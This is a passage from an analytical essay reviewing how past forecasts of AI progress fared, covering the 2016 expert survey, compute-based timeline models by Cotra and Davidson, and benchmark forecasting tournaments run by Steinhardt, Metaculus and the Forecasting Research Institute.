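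The balance also depended on when the survey was scored. According to Alexander, ChatGPT alone met five of the milestones when it appeared in November 2022. If someone had scored the survey a month earlier, probably only five or six milestones would have counted as met, against about nine expected, and the researchers would have seemed to predict progress too early. Because a single system met those five milestones at once, they provide little more evidence about bias than one milestone would.

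The forecast that impressed Alexander most was about high-school essays. He says that 352 experts predicted in 2016 that AI would write them in 2023, and that it did. But only 42 people answered that question, and the 2023 date comes from about half of them, whose median forecast was seven years. The rest were asked how likely AI was to do this by 2026, and their median answer was only 25%. Grace and colleagues combined both groups and gave 2026 as the 50% date in their abstract. The forecast was therefore exactly right by the first group's median, but three years too late by the combined estimate.

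The respondents probably also did not have a separate view of each task. For 13 of the 32 milestones, the median answers were exactly five years for a 10% chance and ten years for a 50% chance. These include assembling any LEGO set, reading aloud like a voice actor, outrunning the fastest people over five kilometres with a two-legged robot, and composing a top-40 hit. Alexander suspects that people choose a number of years that sounds reasonable for a hard but possible problem. If so, some of the 2016 answers were right because the tasks happened to take about ten years. Repeating the questions later would test this idea, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that researchers were asked about the same 32 tasks again in 2022 and 2023.

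### Go and mathematics

The Go milestone required a program to beat the best players after training on only as many games as they had played. Without that condition, the forecast looks as if researchers expected a win at Go many years after AlphaGo had already won. AlphaGo had probably played about 100 million games against itself, and Lee Sedol perhaps 50,000 in his life, so the program would have to learn from about 2,000 times fewer games than AlphaGo did. The median respondent gave an even chance of this happening within eight and a half years, by around the end of 2024. In February 2023 the milestone had not been met but was not yet overdue, so the forecast doesn't count as a miss in either direction.

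The largest error in the survey may turn out to be in mathematics. The median respondent gave AI an even chance of matching the best entrants in the undergraduate Putnam competition by 2051, and of routinely proving theorems publishable in top mathematics journals by 2066. Planned Obsolescence's *hurtling through 2026* (2026) revisits a prediction from January 2026 that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. By the summer, after news that AI had proved dozens of theorems, the author had decided that this prediction had failed, but then looked more closely and found the case more ambiguous. One accepted paper would not show that AI can do this routinely, but the 2066 forecast looks decades too slow if people are already debating in 2026 whether AI has met the journals' standard.

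### Radiologists and driverless cars

One of the best-known forecasts of the deep learning boom was too fast. Geoffrey Hinton, whose group had built the network that won the 2012 ImageNet competition, told a conference in Toronto in autumn 2016 that "people should stop training radiologists now." He thought it "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten, which would be autumn 2026. Boys Who Cried AI, an unsigned online list of failed forecasts, reports that the number of practising radiologists in the US has since grown, that the profession is short of staff, and that radiologists use AI as an aid. In 2025 Hinton told the *New York Times* that he had spoken too broadly, had meant only the analysis of images, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

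The two claims in his forecast have fared differently. Software has matched or beaten radiologists on particular tasks. In 2020, for example, a team at Google reported that its system read mammograms more accurately than six radiologists. But success on particular tasks is far from enough to justify his advice to stop training radiologists.

Car makers and technology companies gave dates too. In December 2015 Elon Musk, the head of Tesla, told *Fortune*, "I think we will have complete autonomy in approximately two years." In August 2016 Ford promised to have a high-volume, fully autonomous vehicle without a steering wheel or pedals "in commercial operation in 2021". A month later John Zimmer, president of the ride-hailing company Lyft, wrote that autonomous fleets would provide most of Lyft's rides within five years. None of this happened on time. Lyft sold its self-driving division in 2021,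 and in 2022 Ford shut down Argo AI, the company it had backed to build the driving system. By 2025 Waymo was selling driverless rides in several American cities, including Phoenix and San Francisco, but people still drive the great majority of cars.

Like Simon's twenty-year forecast, these examples are famous because they were wrong, and lists of failures are just as one-sided. Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines* (2026) contains 44 statements by 30 people, including six statements by Musk, but by design it leaves out every forecast that came true or underestimated the pace of progress. The AI researcher Andrew Ng said that companies could probably automate any mental task that takes a person under a second, "either now or in the near future". Boys Who Cried AI counts even this remark as a failure, using a five-year deadline that Ng never gave.

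The two forecasts describe a different kind of event from the survey's milestones. One well-funded laboratory can meet a milestone by showing that a system can do a task, but replacing radiologists or drivers requires thousands of hospitals or cities to rely on such a system every day. Regulators have to approve it, and in medicine they usually approve software for one type of finding at a time, while a radiologist looks for hundreds. Somebody has to accept liability when the system misses a tumour or hits a pedestrian. The jobs also include work that the benchmark leaves out, such as a radiologist's conversations with the doctors who ordered the scan.

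Rare cases matter more in deployment as well. A failure rate of one in fifty is acceptable in a program that writes high-school essays but would make a car useless. The US has slightly more than one road death per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence, from deaths alone, that its cars' death rate was no higher than one per 100 million miles, a company would need to drive them about 300 million miles without a death. A test fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take almost 14 years to cover that distance.

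## Forecasts built on computing power, 2018 to 2025

The researchers who answered the 2016 survey gave dates without having to explain them. Over the next few years, several forecasters derived their dates from the growth of computing power and published the numbers they assumed. Many of those numbers can now be compared with data, even though the dates are still in the future.

### OpenAI's 2018 trend line

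OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) reported that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. The trend ran from AlexNet, the network that won ImageNet in 2012, to AlphaGo Zero, a successor of AlphaGo that learned only by playing against itself. AlphaGo Zero took more than 300,000 times as much compute to train as AlexNet. Moore's law, with a doubling every two years, would have given only a sevenfold increase. OpenAI estimated how many operations each training run had actually performed, rather than the hardware's theoretical maximum, and fitted a line to the results. AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* reproduces this method.

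Compute that doubles every 3.4 months grows about 11.5-fold a year. Two months after the analysis appeared, *Interpreting AI compute trends* (Carey, 2018) pointed out that this growth would soon become unaffordable. Even if a dollar buys 35% more compute every year, spending on the largest training run has to rise about 8.5-fold a year, which would take it from $5 million to $230 billion in five years.

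Growth in training compute did slow down. Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI systems, has since measured growth of four- to fivefold a year, or a doubling every five to six months. Over seven years, growth of 4.5-fold a year gives an increase of about 37,000-fold, compared with about 27 million-fold on OpenAI's 2018 trend line. GPT-4 took roughly 100 times as much compute to train as GPT-3, which OpenAI had released almost three years earlier. The 2018 trend line would have put that increase at more than 800-fold.

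OpenAI had not forecast that the trend would last, and wrote only that it was worth preparing "as long as this trend continues". Extending the trend into the future was a mistake because part of the growth had come from researchers moving from a couple of graphics cards to large clusters of specialised chips, which they could do only once. The mistake was easy to make, and *On AI and Compute* describes what was probably a common first reaction, that powerful AI must be closer than people thought.

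### Cotra's biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, used the growth of computing power to estimate when people might develop transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did.

Nobody knew how much compute it would take to train such a system, so in her report Cotra estimated the amount from biology. She used four anchors: the computing power of the human brain, the computation a brain performs over a lifetime, the information in the human genome, and the computation that all animals performed over the course of evolution. The lifetime anchor is the simplest. If a brain performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, it performs about 10²⁴ in 30 years, only around ten times what it took to train GPT-3. The evolution anchor is many orders of magnitude larger.

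The brain anchor carried much of the weight. Here Cotra imagined a neural network about as powerful as a brain and trained much as engineers train networks today. The compute needed is then roughly the product of three numbers:

training compute = operations per second of experience × seconds of experience per training example × number of examples

The middle number, which Cotra called the horizon length, is the time it takes to find out whether the system has done well. Predicting the next word gives an answer almost at once, but running an experiment may take days. Suppose the network performs 10¹⁵ operations per second and needs 10¹³ examples. Training then takes 10²⁸ operations if the horizon is one second, and 3,600 times as many if it is an hour. She was unsure which horizon and which anchor were right, so she gave each a weight and combined them into one probability distribution.

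She then estimated how much compute developers could buy. She expected the most expensive training run to cost $1 billion in 2025 and $100 billion in 2040. She capped spending at 1% of the GDP of the largest national economy, because it could not rise that fast forever. Her reference points were the Manhattan Project, which cost about 1.7% of a year's GDP over five years, and the Apollo programme, which cost about 3.6% over its four peak years. She also assumed that the price of compute would halve every two and a half years and that better algorithms would reduce the compute needed by a factor of roughly 1.3 a year.

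Under these assumptions, spending rises 100-fold between 2025 and 2040 and the price of computing halves six times, so the largest training run grows 6,400-fold. Better algorithms also make each operation about 51 times as effective. Together, these changes let developers in 2040 do the equivalent of about 330,000 times as much training as in 2025. The probability for any year is the share of Cotra's distribution of training requirements that developers could afford by then.

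Scott Alexander went through Cotra's method step by step in *Biological Anchors*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, and thought it more careful than its critics allowed. He reports that it gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. Cotra's own median was 2050, which she moved to 2040 in August 2022. Some of her corrections concerned the price of compute. She had based it on a chip that was about to be replaced by a new one with two to three times as much computing power per dollar. She had also used public rental prices, although large companies pay two to three times less, and had assumed that developers use a third of a chip's capacity, although they had since reached about half. Together these corrections make compute 6 to 13 times cheaper than she had assumed.

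### Davidson adds feedback

In 2023 Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, extended Cotra's model. His central quantity was effective compute, which Open Philanthropy defines as physical compute multiplied by the quality of the software. If new software reaches the same ability with a tenth of the compute, each operation counts as ten. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes such an improvement as a leftward shift in the curve that plots a model's ability against its training compute. Effective compute is the amount of compute the old algorithm would have needed for the same result.

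*What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (Davidson, 2023) defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can readily perform every cognitive task as well as a human professional. "Readily" means that organisations could make the necessary adjustments within a year, and at a profit. In Davidson's central estimate, raising the share of tasks that AI can perform from 1% to 20% takes a 100-fold increase in effective compute, and raising it from 20% to 100% takes a further 10,000-fold increase.

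Davidson's model, unlike Cotra's, includes AI's effect on its own development. AI that can do part of the research on chips and algorithms speeds up that research, and its growing usefulness attracts more investment. The final stage of development is therefore short. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, Davidson expected AI to go from being able to do 20% of jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years.

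Davidson's median for AGI was 2043, about ten years earlier than the date from Cotra's model. Kannegieter sent him a review with five arguments for later dates.

### The inputs compared with data

*Takeoff speeds update* (Crox, 2025) puts Epoch's measurements into Davidson's model. The table compares the growth rates in the original interactive model with Epoch's, using the parameters Crox lists. Each figure is an annual multiple, so 1.3 means 30% growth per year.

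| Input | Davidson's model | Epoch's measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on training | 1.9 | 2.5 |
| Compute per dollar | barely above 1 | 1.35 to 1.6 |
| Physical training compute | about 1.9 | 4 to 5 |
| Algorithmic efficiency | about 1.3 | about 3 |
| Effective compute | about 2.5 | about 12 |

In Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Alexander concluded from Crox's work that Cotra and Davidson had come close on spending and price and had gone badly wrong only on algorithms, where progress was about 200% a year instead of 30%. (He gives slightly lower totals, with physical compute growing 3.6-fold and effective compute 10.7-fold.)

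This seems right for Cotra. She expected the price of compute to halve every two and a half years, which means 32% more compute per dollar each year. That is very near the low end of Epoch's range, although her starting price was too high. Crox mentions an Epoch estimate that GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, cost $400 million to train. Cotra's forecast of $1 billion for 2025 was too high by a factor of only two and a half, after a period in which she had expected spending to double every six months.

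Later forecasters did much worse. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, one team's median forecast for the most expensive AI experiment by the end of 2024 was $25 million. The comparison of the tournament with Cotra's model by the institute and Hadshar quotes the forecasters' reasons. Costs seemed to have been stuck at around $10 million for some years, technology companies were tightening their belts, and text for training was running short. They had extended a short pause in spending, much as readers of OpenAI's analysis had extended a short burst. On the price of compute, five of one team's eight forecasters had used outdated data. When Hadshar and the institute put the superforecasters' numbers into Cotra's model, the chance of affording transformative AI was 35% by 2070, whereas Cotra's own numbers had given about 46% by 2050. (Superforecasters are people selected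 for their accuracy in earlier tournaments.)

Alexander's verdict is too generous to Davidson. Davidson's model had physical compute growing about 1.9-fold a year, but the annual growth factor Epoch measured was about 2.4 times as large. The model also underestimated algorithmic progress by a similar factor, 2.3. Part of the compute shortfall arose because training runs got longer, which neither Cotra nor Davidson had included.

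If algorithms improve threefold a year but a forecaster assumes 1.3-fold, the forecast will be too low by a factor of about 65 after five years, since (3.0/1.3)⁵ ≈ 65. At the 2.5-fold annual growth in Davidson's model, making up the difference would take another four and a half years.

The assumed growth rate affects distant dates even more. Crox estimated that the best models of late 2024 had used about 10²⁷ operations of effective compute, while Davidson's original requirement for AGI was 10³⁶. Closing that gap would take almost 23 years if effective compute grew 2.5-fold a year, and a little over eight years if it grew 12-fold. When Crox entered cautious versions of Epoch's growth rates into the full model, the forecast date for automating the whole economy moved from about 2040 to late 2034.

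### Why Cotra's source was too slow

Cotra took her rate of algorithmic progress mainly from a study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown at OpenAI. They retrained six image-recognition models from 2012 to 2019 and measured how much compute each needed to match AlexNet's original performance. The best 2019 model needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet, so the requirement had halved every 16 months.

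That is an improvement of about 70% a year. Cotra lowered it to 30% because she thought researchers could improve faster on one narrow, well-defined test than on general ability, which might depend on separate advances in vision, language and movement. Her adjustment caused the smaller part of the error. If she had used the study's rate unchanged, the shortfall after five years would still have been 18-fold, and her adjustment multiplied this by about 3.6.

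The study measured progress on a task that had become easy. AlexNet's accuracy was the best in the world in 2012, but by 2019 new models far exceeded it, and researchers had already found many of the ways to reach it with little compute. Alexander reports later research that measured a tenfold difference in the speed of algorithmic progress between easy and hard tasks. Some inventions also help only large models. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, beats older designs at present-day scale but does worse at small scale, so a test on small models would miss its main benefit. Josephson, in *How Fast Can Algorithms Advance Capabilities?*, describes similar evidence that the improvements that help most at scale also need the most compute to discover.

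There were signs of faster progress at the time. OpenAI's *AI and efficiency*, a summary of the same study, reports that the transformer beat a translation system from three years earlier with 61 times less compute, an improvement of almost fourfold a year. In Go, AlphaZero matched the year-old AlphaGo Zero with eight times less compute. However, each comparison involves only two systems and starts or ends with a famous success, so both probably exaggerate the usual pace.

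Cotra wrote that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other part of her model. She acknowledged that she knew of only one other systematic study of it, and most of that study predated the deep learning boom. Yet she considered her forecasts of hardware prices the most likely to be "knowably mistaken", though the growth rate she used for them turned out to be close to the actual rate.

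### How fast do algorithms improve?

The figure of 200% a year is uncertain. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three estimates that seem to agree, though according to the essay they probably don't measure the same thing. Epoch found that the compute needed for a given performance halves about every eight months, a 2.8-fold improvement each year. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, guessed fourfold, and a study of prices found about threefold.

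Other estimates are much further apart. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) compared models from 2023 to 2025 and found an improvement of 16- to 60-fold a year. It measured catch-up progress, or how much less compute later developers need to reach a level that somebody has already reached, and it included improvements made after the main training run. A commenter on the LessWrong version objected that the result depends on a few models, such as Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers had made up for inefficient algorithms with huge amounts of compute. Estimated progress will be very fast if the comparison starts from an inefficient model.

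Some critics think efficiency is growing more slowly than Epoch estimates, because Epoch counts reductions in the computing power needed for existing abilities as progress towards new ones. To allow for this, Crox included a scenario with growth of only 1.5-fold a year. Over five years, 1.5-fold growth multiplies efficiency by about 8, threefold growth by 243, and 16-fold growth by about a million. If the critics are right, Cotra's figure of 1.3-fold a year was nearly correct, and her model needs much less correction than Alexander thought.

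One problem with effective compute is that it treats a better algorithm as a fixed multiplier on compute. If a new method saves half the compute in a small model and nine-tenths in a large one, no single number describes the gain. Epoch's method also can't fully separate the effect of better algorithms from that of better training data.

### How much compute is enough?

A more basic objection is that the biological anchors may be irrelevant. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of MIRI, argued in 2021 that we can't infer how much computation a machine needs from how much a brain uses, because engineers will build the machine differently. He also thought that new methods arrive unpredictably and can suddenly reduce the computation AI needs by a large amount, so a model with only gradual progress in algorithms would give dates that are too late.

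*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* (2026) makes a similar case against the anchors. In Cotra's estimate of the computation done by all animals during evolution, more than 90% came from nematodes, a group of tiny worms. If the thinking done by individual worms had no influence on how humans evolved, the total is meaningless. Alexander had replied that the very high and very low anchors cancel out. Keeping only the anchors based on the human brain, with horizons of hours to days, barely changes the model's dates.

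The essay responds by imagining an economist who forecasts 2.5% growth but includes one scenario in which aliens arrive and another in which Christ returns. These scenarios also cancel out, but a prime minister would still stop trusting the economist. The essay admits that the comparison is unfair to Cotra. Showing that the middle estimate barely changes without the silly ones is a proper test of whether they matter. However, Alexander's test doesn't address the main doubt, which is that the brain anchor could also be wrong.

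The disagreement is about when rough estimates work. A common way to estimate an unknown quantity is to multiply several guesses and hope that their errors partly cancel. If five guesses are each wrong by a factor of two, in random directions, the product is typically wrong by a factor of less than five. This works for estimating the number of car dealerships in a country, where each guess concerns something familiar. It fails if one guess has no connection with the truth, which may be the case for the guess about how much computing power transformative AI requires.

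Alexander's best evidence for the method is that after 2020 AI did improve mainly through larger training runs and better use of compute, as Cotra had assumed and many of her critics had not. But recent progress also came from letting models reason for longer before they answer, which takes compute when people use a model as well as when developers train it. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* counts this as the kind of change in method that Yudkowsky had warned about. A commenter disagreed, arguing that long reasoning soon costs more than hiring a person and so can't replace larger training runs for most work.

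Other modellers have kept the structure of Cotra's model and replaced the anchors. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* uses scaling laws to bound the compute needed for a transformative system. These laws describe how a network's errors fall as its training compute grows. Crox started from existing systems. He guessed that the best models of late 2024 could automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks, and used Davidson's curve to work out how much more compute the rest would take. This lowered the requirement from 10³⁶ to 2 × 10³² operations.

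That change alone moved Davidson's date from 2040 to 2032, further than Epoch's growth rates had moved it. With both changes, the date was late 2028. Crox's overall estimate of around 2030 is the mean of three scenarios, and in the central one, full automation arrives in 2027 or 2028. The growth rates are based on measurements, but the 2.5% is a judgement, and Crox calls that part of his update more debatable.

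Accurate inputs would not show that the final date is right. Alexander calls Cotra's conclusion "twenty years too late", but transformative AI doesn't exist yet, so he is comparing it with newer forecasts. In Crox's aggressive scenario, AI can automate all tasks by the end of 2026. That date can be checked much sooner than Cotra's, and it now looks far too early.

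## Tournament forecasts of benchmark scores, 2021 to 2025

Forecasts of benchmark scores can be checked within a few years, unlike the dates that the compute models predict, which nobody can check yet. Organisers of three tournaments collected such forecasts between 2019 and 2022. Participants mostly underestimated the scores that AI systems would reach on tests of language and mathematics, and some of their errors were very large. They also overestimated progress in some cases, and those errors help to explain the underestimates.

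### The first year of Steinhardt's contest

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, who teaches machine learning at Berkeley, asked forecasters to predict the best score any AI system would reach on four benchmarks by 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. Open Philanthropy funded the contest, which ran on Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate probabilities. The forecasters did not come from Good Judgment, the organisation that made the term "superforecasters" known, though later accounts often call them that. Each forecaster gave a probability distribution over possible scores, so Steinhardt could check both the middle of the forecast and its width.

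Two of the benchmarks test language models. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and MATH is a set of problems, without answer choices, from contests for strong high-school students. The other two test vision. Something Something v2 tests whether a system can recognise what people are doing in short videos, and adversarial CIFAR-10 tests whether it can label small photographs subtly altered to fool it.

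MATH looked especially hard. When the benchmark appeared in January 2021, the best model solved only about 7% of the problems, while computer science undergraduates solved between 40% and 90% (Ajeya Cotra, *Language models surprised us*, 2023). A reader of Cotra's post thought the students' scores made the problems sound harder than they are, since the students had one hour for 20 problems and no calculator. The researchers who built MATH found that scores rose very slowly as models grew, and concluded that if this continued, substantial progress would need better algorithms as well as larger models.

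| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result | Result minus forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | +37.6 points |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | +10.4 points |
| Something Something v2 | 73.0% | 75.3% | +2.3 points |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 | 70.4% | 66.6% | −3.8 points |

The results for MATH and MMLU both fell outside the forecasters' 90% confidence intervals. Forecasters had thought even a score of 20% on MATH extremely unlikely. The vision forecasts were much closer, but progress on altered photographs was slower than predicted. Steinhardt found this pattern worrying because abilities had improved faster than expected, while resistance to altered inputs, a safety property, had improved more slowly.

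Some of the error on MATH comes from the S-curve, but it is still much larger than the error on MMLU when both are measured in odds instead of percentage points. The forecasters expected the odds of a correct answer on MATH to double about once in the first year and almost four times by 2025, which would bring the score to 52%. The odds actually doubled almost four times in the first ten months. On MMLU, the forecasters expected 0.75 doublings, and there were 1.4.

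The forecasters beat the no-change forecast, which would have missed by 43 points on MATH and by about 24 on MMLU, where the best score in 2021 was 44%. Steinhardt would have done worse than they did. When he first saw their forecast of 52% on MATH for 2025, he wrote that he wasn't sure the top of his own range would have reached 50%. He also thought he expected faster progress than most of his colleagues, though none of them had recorded a forecast to compare with his.

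The size of the error on MATH depended on when Google published one result. Minerva, a Google language model trained on a large amount of mathematical text, scored 50.3%, and Google published the score on 29 June, the day before the deadline. According to Cotra, the best previously published score was about 7%, although Google's researchers mentioned an unpublished result of about 20%. If Google had published Minerva two days later, Steinhardt might have had to conclude that the forecast of 12.7% overestimated progress. The forecasters' prediction of 21% for June 2023 would still have been too low.

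### Were the forecasters simply not good enough?

Steinhardt considered whether he had paid forecasters too little or recruited the wrong people. The prize pool was $5,000 per benchmark to cover all four years, or about $20 for each yearly forecast by each of the 60 to 70 participants. One participant later suggested that Hypermind's traders knew less about AI than forecasters elsewhere, and that the platform's display of current scores might have led uninformed forecasters to predict lower scores.

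But better-paid specialists made a similar error. Steinhardt had paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a group with a good forecasting record and a particular interest in AI, to forecast the MATH score in 2026. Its members gave only about a 25% chance that the score would exceed 50.3% by then. They used a different tool that let them draw any distribution, so neither low pay nor the platform's limitations can explain their forecast.

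### The second year

After these results, Steinhardt published his own numerical forecasts for June 2023 in *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023*. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) compared them with the outcomes a year later. The best score on MATH was 69.6%, at the 41st percentile of his distribution, so he had given a 41% chance to a lower score. The best score on MMLU was 86.4%, at his 66th percentile. His forecast was slightly too high on MATH and slightly too low on MMLU, but both results were well within his range. The combined Metaculus forecast from the same date was similar, and he judged it a little better than his own.

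Hypermind's forecasters did less well than Steinhardt, although they had about four more weeks, until mid-August 2022, to update their forecasts. Their range for MATH included the result, but the MMLU result was far above their range for that benchmark. In July their median for MMLU was 72.5%. Steinhardt had pointed out publicly that combining the advantages of two existing models would already give about 74%, so a forecaster could have reached a higher number without predicting any new invention.

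Steinhardt also looked at forecasts from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which experts and superforecasters answered the same questions. He ranked Metaculus and himself first, followed by the XPT's AI experts, its superforecasters and finally Hypermind. Because the XPT had asked about 2024, not 2023, he judged its forecasts provisionally against the newer Metaculus forecast for 2024. A year earlier, hallway conversations had led him to believe that AI researchers underestimated progress more than professional forecasters did. He now suspected that researchers do better when they write down numbers and have a small reward for accuracy, or that the researchers who volunteer forecasts are better forecasters.

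Sarma and colleagues say that in the second year machine learning researchers improved their calibration while superforecasters continued to underestimate progress. But the researchers in the two years were different people. The evidence about them in the first year was Steinhardt's reaction to the forecasts and his guess about his colleagues. In the second year, it was a pair of forecasts Steinhardt made just after he had been publicly surprised, along with forecasts from a small group of volunteers. Steinhardt can be said to have learned from the first year, but it is less clear that machine learning researchers as a group did.

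### Why the scores came as a surprise

When the first forecasts closed, hardly anyone had tested models on MATH. The published results came from a version of GPT-2 trained on similar problems and from GPT-3 after it was shown a few examples, which were too few results to extrapolate from reliably. A commenter on Steinhardt's first-year results suggested looking at how much scores on other benchmarks had improved in the year after their publication. On LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage, the best score rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year. A forecaster who knew of such cases could still have expected slow progress on MATH but would have had reason to give a much wider range.

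Many of the ranges were too narrow. Hypermind's software limited how wide a distribution people could draw, and the forecaster Eli Lifland thought there was a 40% chance that this limit explained why the MMLU result fell outside his range. For MATH, he had not used the full width available, and he thought the result would very probably have been above his 95th percentile even with better software.

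The forecasts for 2024 show how much the width of a forecast's range can matter. Steinhardt and the XPT's AI experts had almost the same median for MATH, 80.7% and 80%, but his 95th percentile was 97.5% and theirs was 95%. A forecaster's 95th percentile should leave only a 5% chance of a higher score. By August 2023, Metaculus gave a 7% chance that the MATH score would exceed Steinhardt's 95th percentile and a 15% chance that it would exceed the AI experts'. For the superforecasters' 95th percentiles, the chance was 25% on MATH and 50% on MMLU, which means their 95th percentile for MMLU was Metaculus's median.

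The largest part of the surprise came from new methods. Language models had answered mathematics problems more or less directly. Researchers found that models did much better if they first wrote out the steps, a method called chain-of-thought. They could also have the model solve a problem many times and take the most common answer. A model that is right in only 40 of 100 attempts can still produce the correct final answer this way if the 60 wrong attempts give many different answers. The earlier trend did not reflect these methods because nobody had used them on the benchmark.

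The MATH paper was therefore right that larger models alone would not be enough. This implied slow progress only if better methods were also slow to arrive, a condition readers could easily miss. Google had better methods working within eighteen months.

Steinhardt made the possible improvements explicit when he forecast the 2023 scores, which lets one see where such reasoning goes wrong. For MATH he listed better voting, more training data, better step-by-step reasoning and larger or better-trained models, and could easily imagine a gain of 14 points in total. He expected only some of them to happen. In fact most did, and he later estimated the contributions to a gain of about 18 points:

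| Source of the gain on MATH, 2022 to 2023 | Steinhardt's rough estimate |
|---|---|
| Training on the model's own correct step-by-step solutions | +8 points |
| A larger model | +5 points |
| A better balance between model size and training data | +4 points |
| More general training data | +2 points |
| Less training on mathematical text | −1 point |

The estimates are guesses, since OpenAI had published few details of how it trained GPT-4, the model behind the new record. They still show that Steinhardt made two errors in opposite directions. He forgot that new models would be trained on more data as well as being larger, and that a new model can be worse than the old one in some respects. A forecast that adds up known improvements will tend to underestimate progress if it leaves no room for unknown ones. Steinhardt had also looked at the overall trend, and his median forecast was slightly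 above the actual score.

### The Metaculus AI Progress Tournament

Open Philanthropy's earlier tournament on Metaculus covered a wider range of questions, which makes it a better test of whether forecasters underestimated AI progress in general. Forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing and publications. Javier Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, found that they also overestimated economic measures, such as the market value of technology companies, but by so little that chance could explain it.

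The difference between benchmarks and the other three groups is harder to explain by chance. Prieto found p-values below 0.01 in a regression comparing each group with benchmarks, though in another test the range for economic questions slightly overlapped the range for benchmarks.

Prieto notes that these results are only weak evidence that AI does better on tests than people expect and has less effect on the world than they expect. Besides the supercomputers that have little to do with AI, he mentions that the number of papers published over six months may mostly reflect the dates of conferences. In a discussion of the post, he added that the largest errors on computing came from a rise in the price of graphics cards, probably because of supply problems after the pandemic and demand from cryptocurrency miners. These factors have little to do with whether people were wrong about AI. Most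 of the questions also closed before the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4 or resolved soon after, so they provide little evidence about AI's economic effects since then.

The forecasts were not very accurate overall, despite the prize money. The average log score was 0.701, compared with 2.17 for all resolved numerical questions on Metaculus. If the logarithm is base 2, forecasters typically gave the true value about 1.6 times the probability it would get from an even spread over the range, while the factor for the site as a whole is about 4.5. Prieto could not tell whether the questions were harder than usual or had attracted less careful forecasts.

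The comparison is a little unfair because many of the AI questions closed more than a year before they resolved, which is unusual for Metaculus. About 70% of the forecasts scored above zero, which is better than it looks. Someone who gives the correct probabilities for the sum of two fair dice will beat an even spread over the eleven possible sums only two times out of three, because the even spread scores better whenever a rare sum comes up. Prieto found no relation between accuracy and either the time from closing to resolution or the number of forecasters.

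The forecasts that predicted too much progress were also badly calibrated. If forecasts are well calibrated, the true value falls between the 10th and 50th percentiles four times as often as below the 10th. In this tournament, when the true value was below the median, it was more likely to be below the 10th percentile than above it. The ranges were therefore too narrow on the low side as well, which a general tendency to underestimate AI does not easily explain.

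Not every earlier set of forecasts was biased toward underestimating the speed of AI progress. Prieto cites a July 2021 analysis of 64 Metaculus questions about AI that found weak, inconclusive signs that forecasters had overestimated it. A smaller Metaculus series from 2019 and 2020, answered by leading forecasters and AI safety experts, showed no bias over 34 resolved questions and had a better average log score of 1.766 on the numeric ones. These comparisons mix different kinds of questions, but they do not support the idea that Metaculus forecasters had always underestimated progress.

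### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a more elaborate tournament, the XPT, between June and October 2022. It asked 80 superforecasters and 89 experts to estimate the risk of disasters from AI, disease and nuclear war, and to forecast many nearer-term events. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) describes four stages in which participants forecast, explained their reasons and revised their answers in discussion with a team. They could earn money for accurate forecasts and for persuasive explanations. Few changed their minds, according to the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. Forecasting closed on 31 October, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

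The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares forecasts with outcomes for the 38 of 172 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Four of the questions concerned AI's performance on MATH, MMLU, QuALITY (a set of questions about long texts) and the International Mathematical Olympiad. The Olympiad question was about the year in which AI would win a gold medal, and AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025.

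| Outcome | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score reached | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score reached | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score reached | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated the pace of progress on all four, and the superforecasters underestimated it more. On the Olympiad, the experts had given the event almost four times the probability that the superforecasters had, but the two groups' Brier scores are close, at 0.84 for the experts and 0.95 for the superforecasters. Their log scores differ more, at −2.5 and −3.8 with natural logarithms.

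These groups had an advantage over the people who answered Steinhardt's questions in 2021, because Google published Minerva during the tournament. The superforecasters did not use this information at first. Steinhardt reports that their initial 95th percentile for the MATH score in 2024 was 55%, when Minerva had just reached 50%. The experts' first forecasts were much higher, perhaps only because they had heard about Minerva's result in time. One participant cited Steinhardt's first-year results as "a warning to not underestimate future progress". The superforecasters then raised their forecasts, but not by enough.

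The experts' better result on AI is weak evidence about AI researchers in general, because the sample was small and unusual. Hadshar counts only nine AI experts who forecast the date of advanced AI, and five who answered another long-range AI question. A reader commenting on the institute's announcement pointed out that 51% of the experts had dropped out of the tournament, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, and suspected that the experts who stayed were unusually open to unorthodox ideas. People who expect fast AI progress may also be more likely to join a tournament about existential risk.

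### Spending on training

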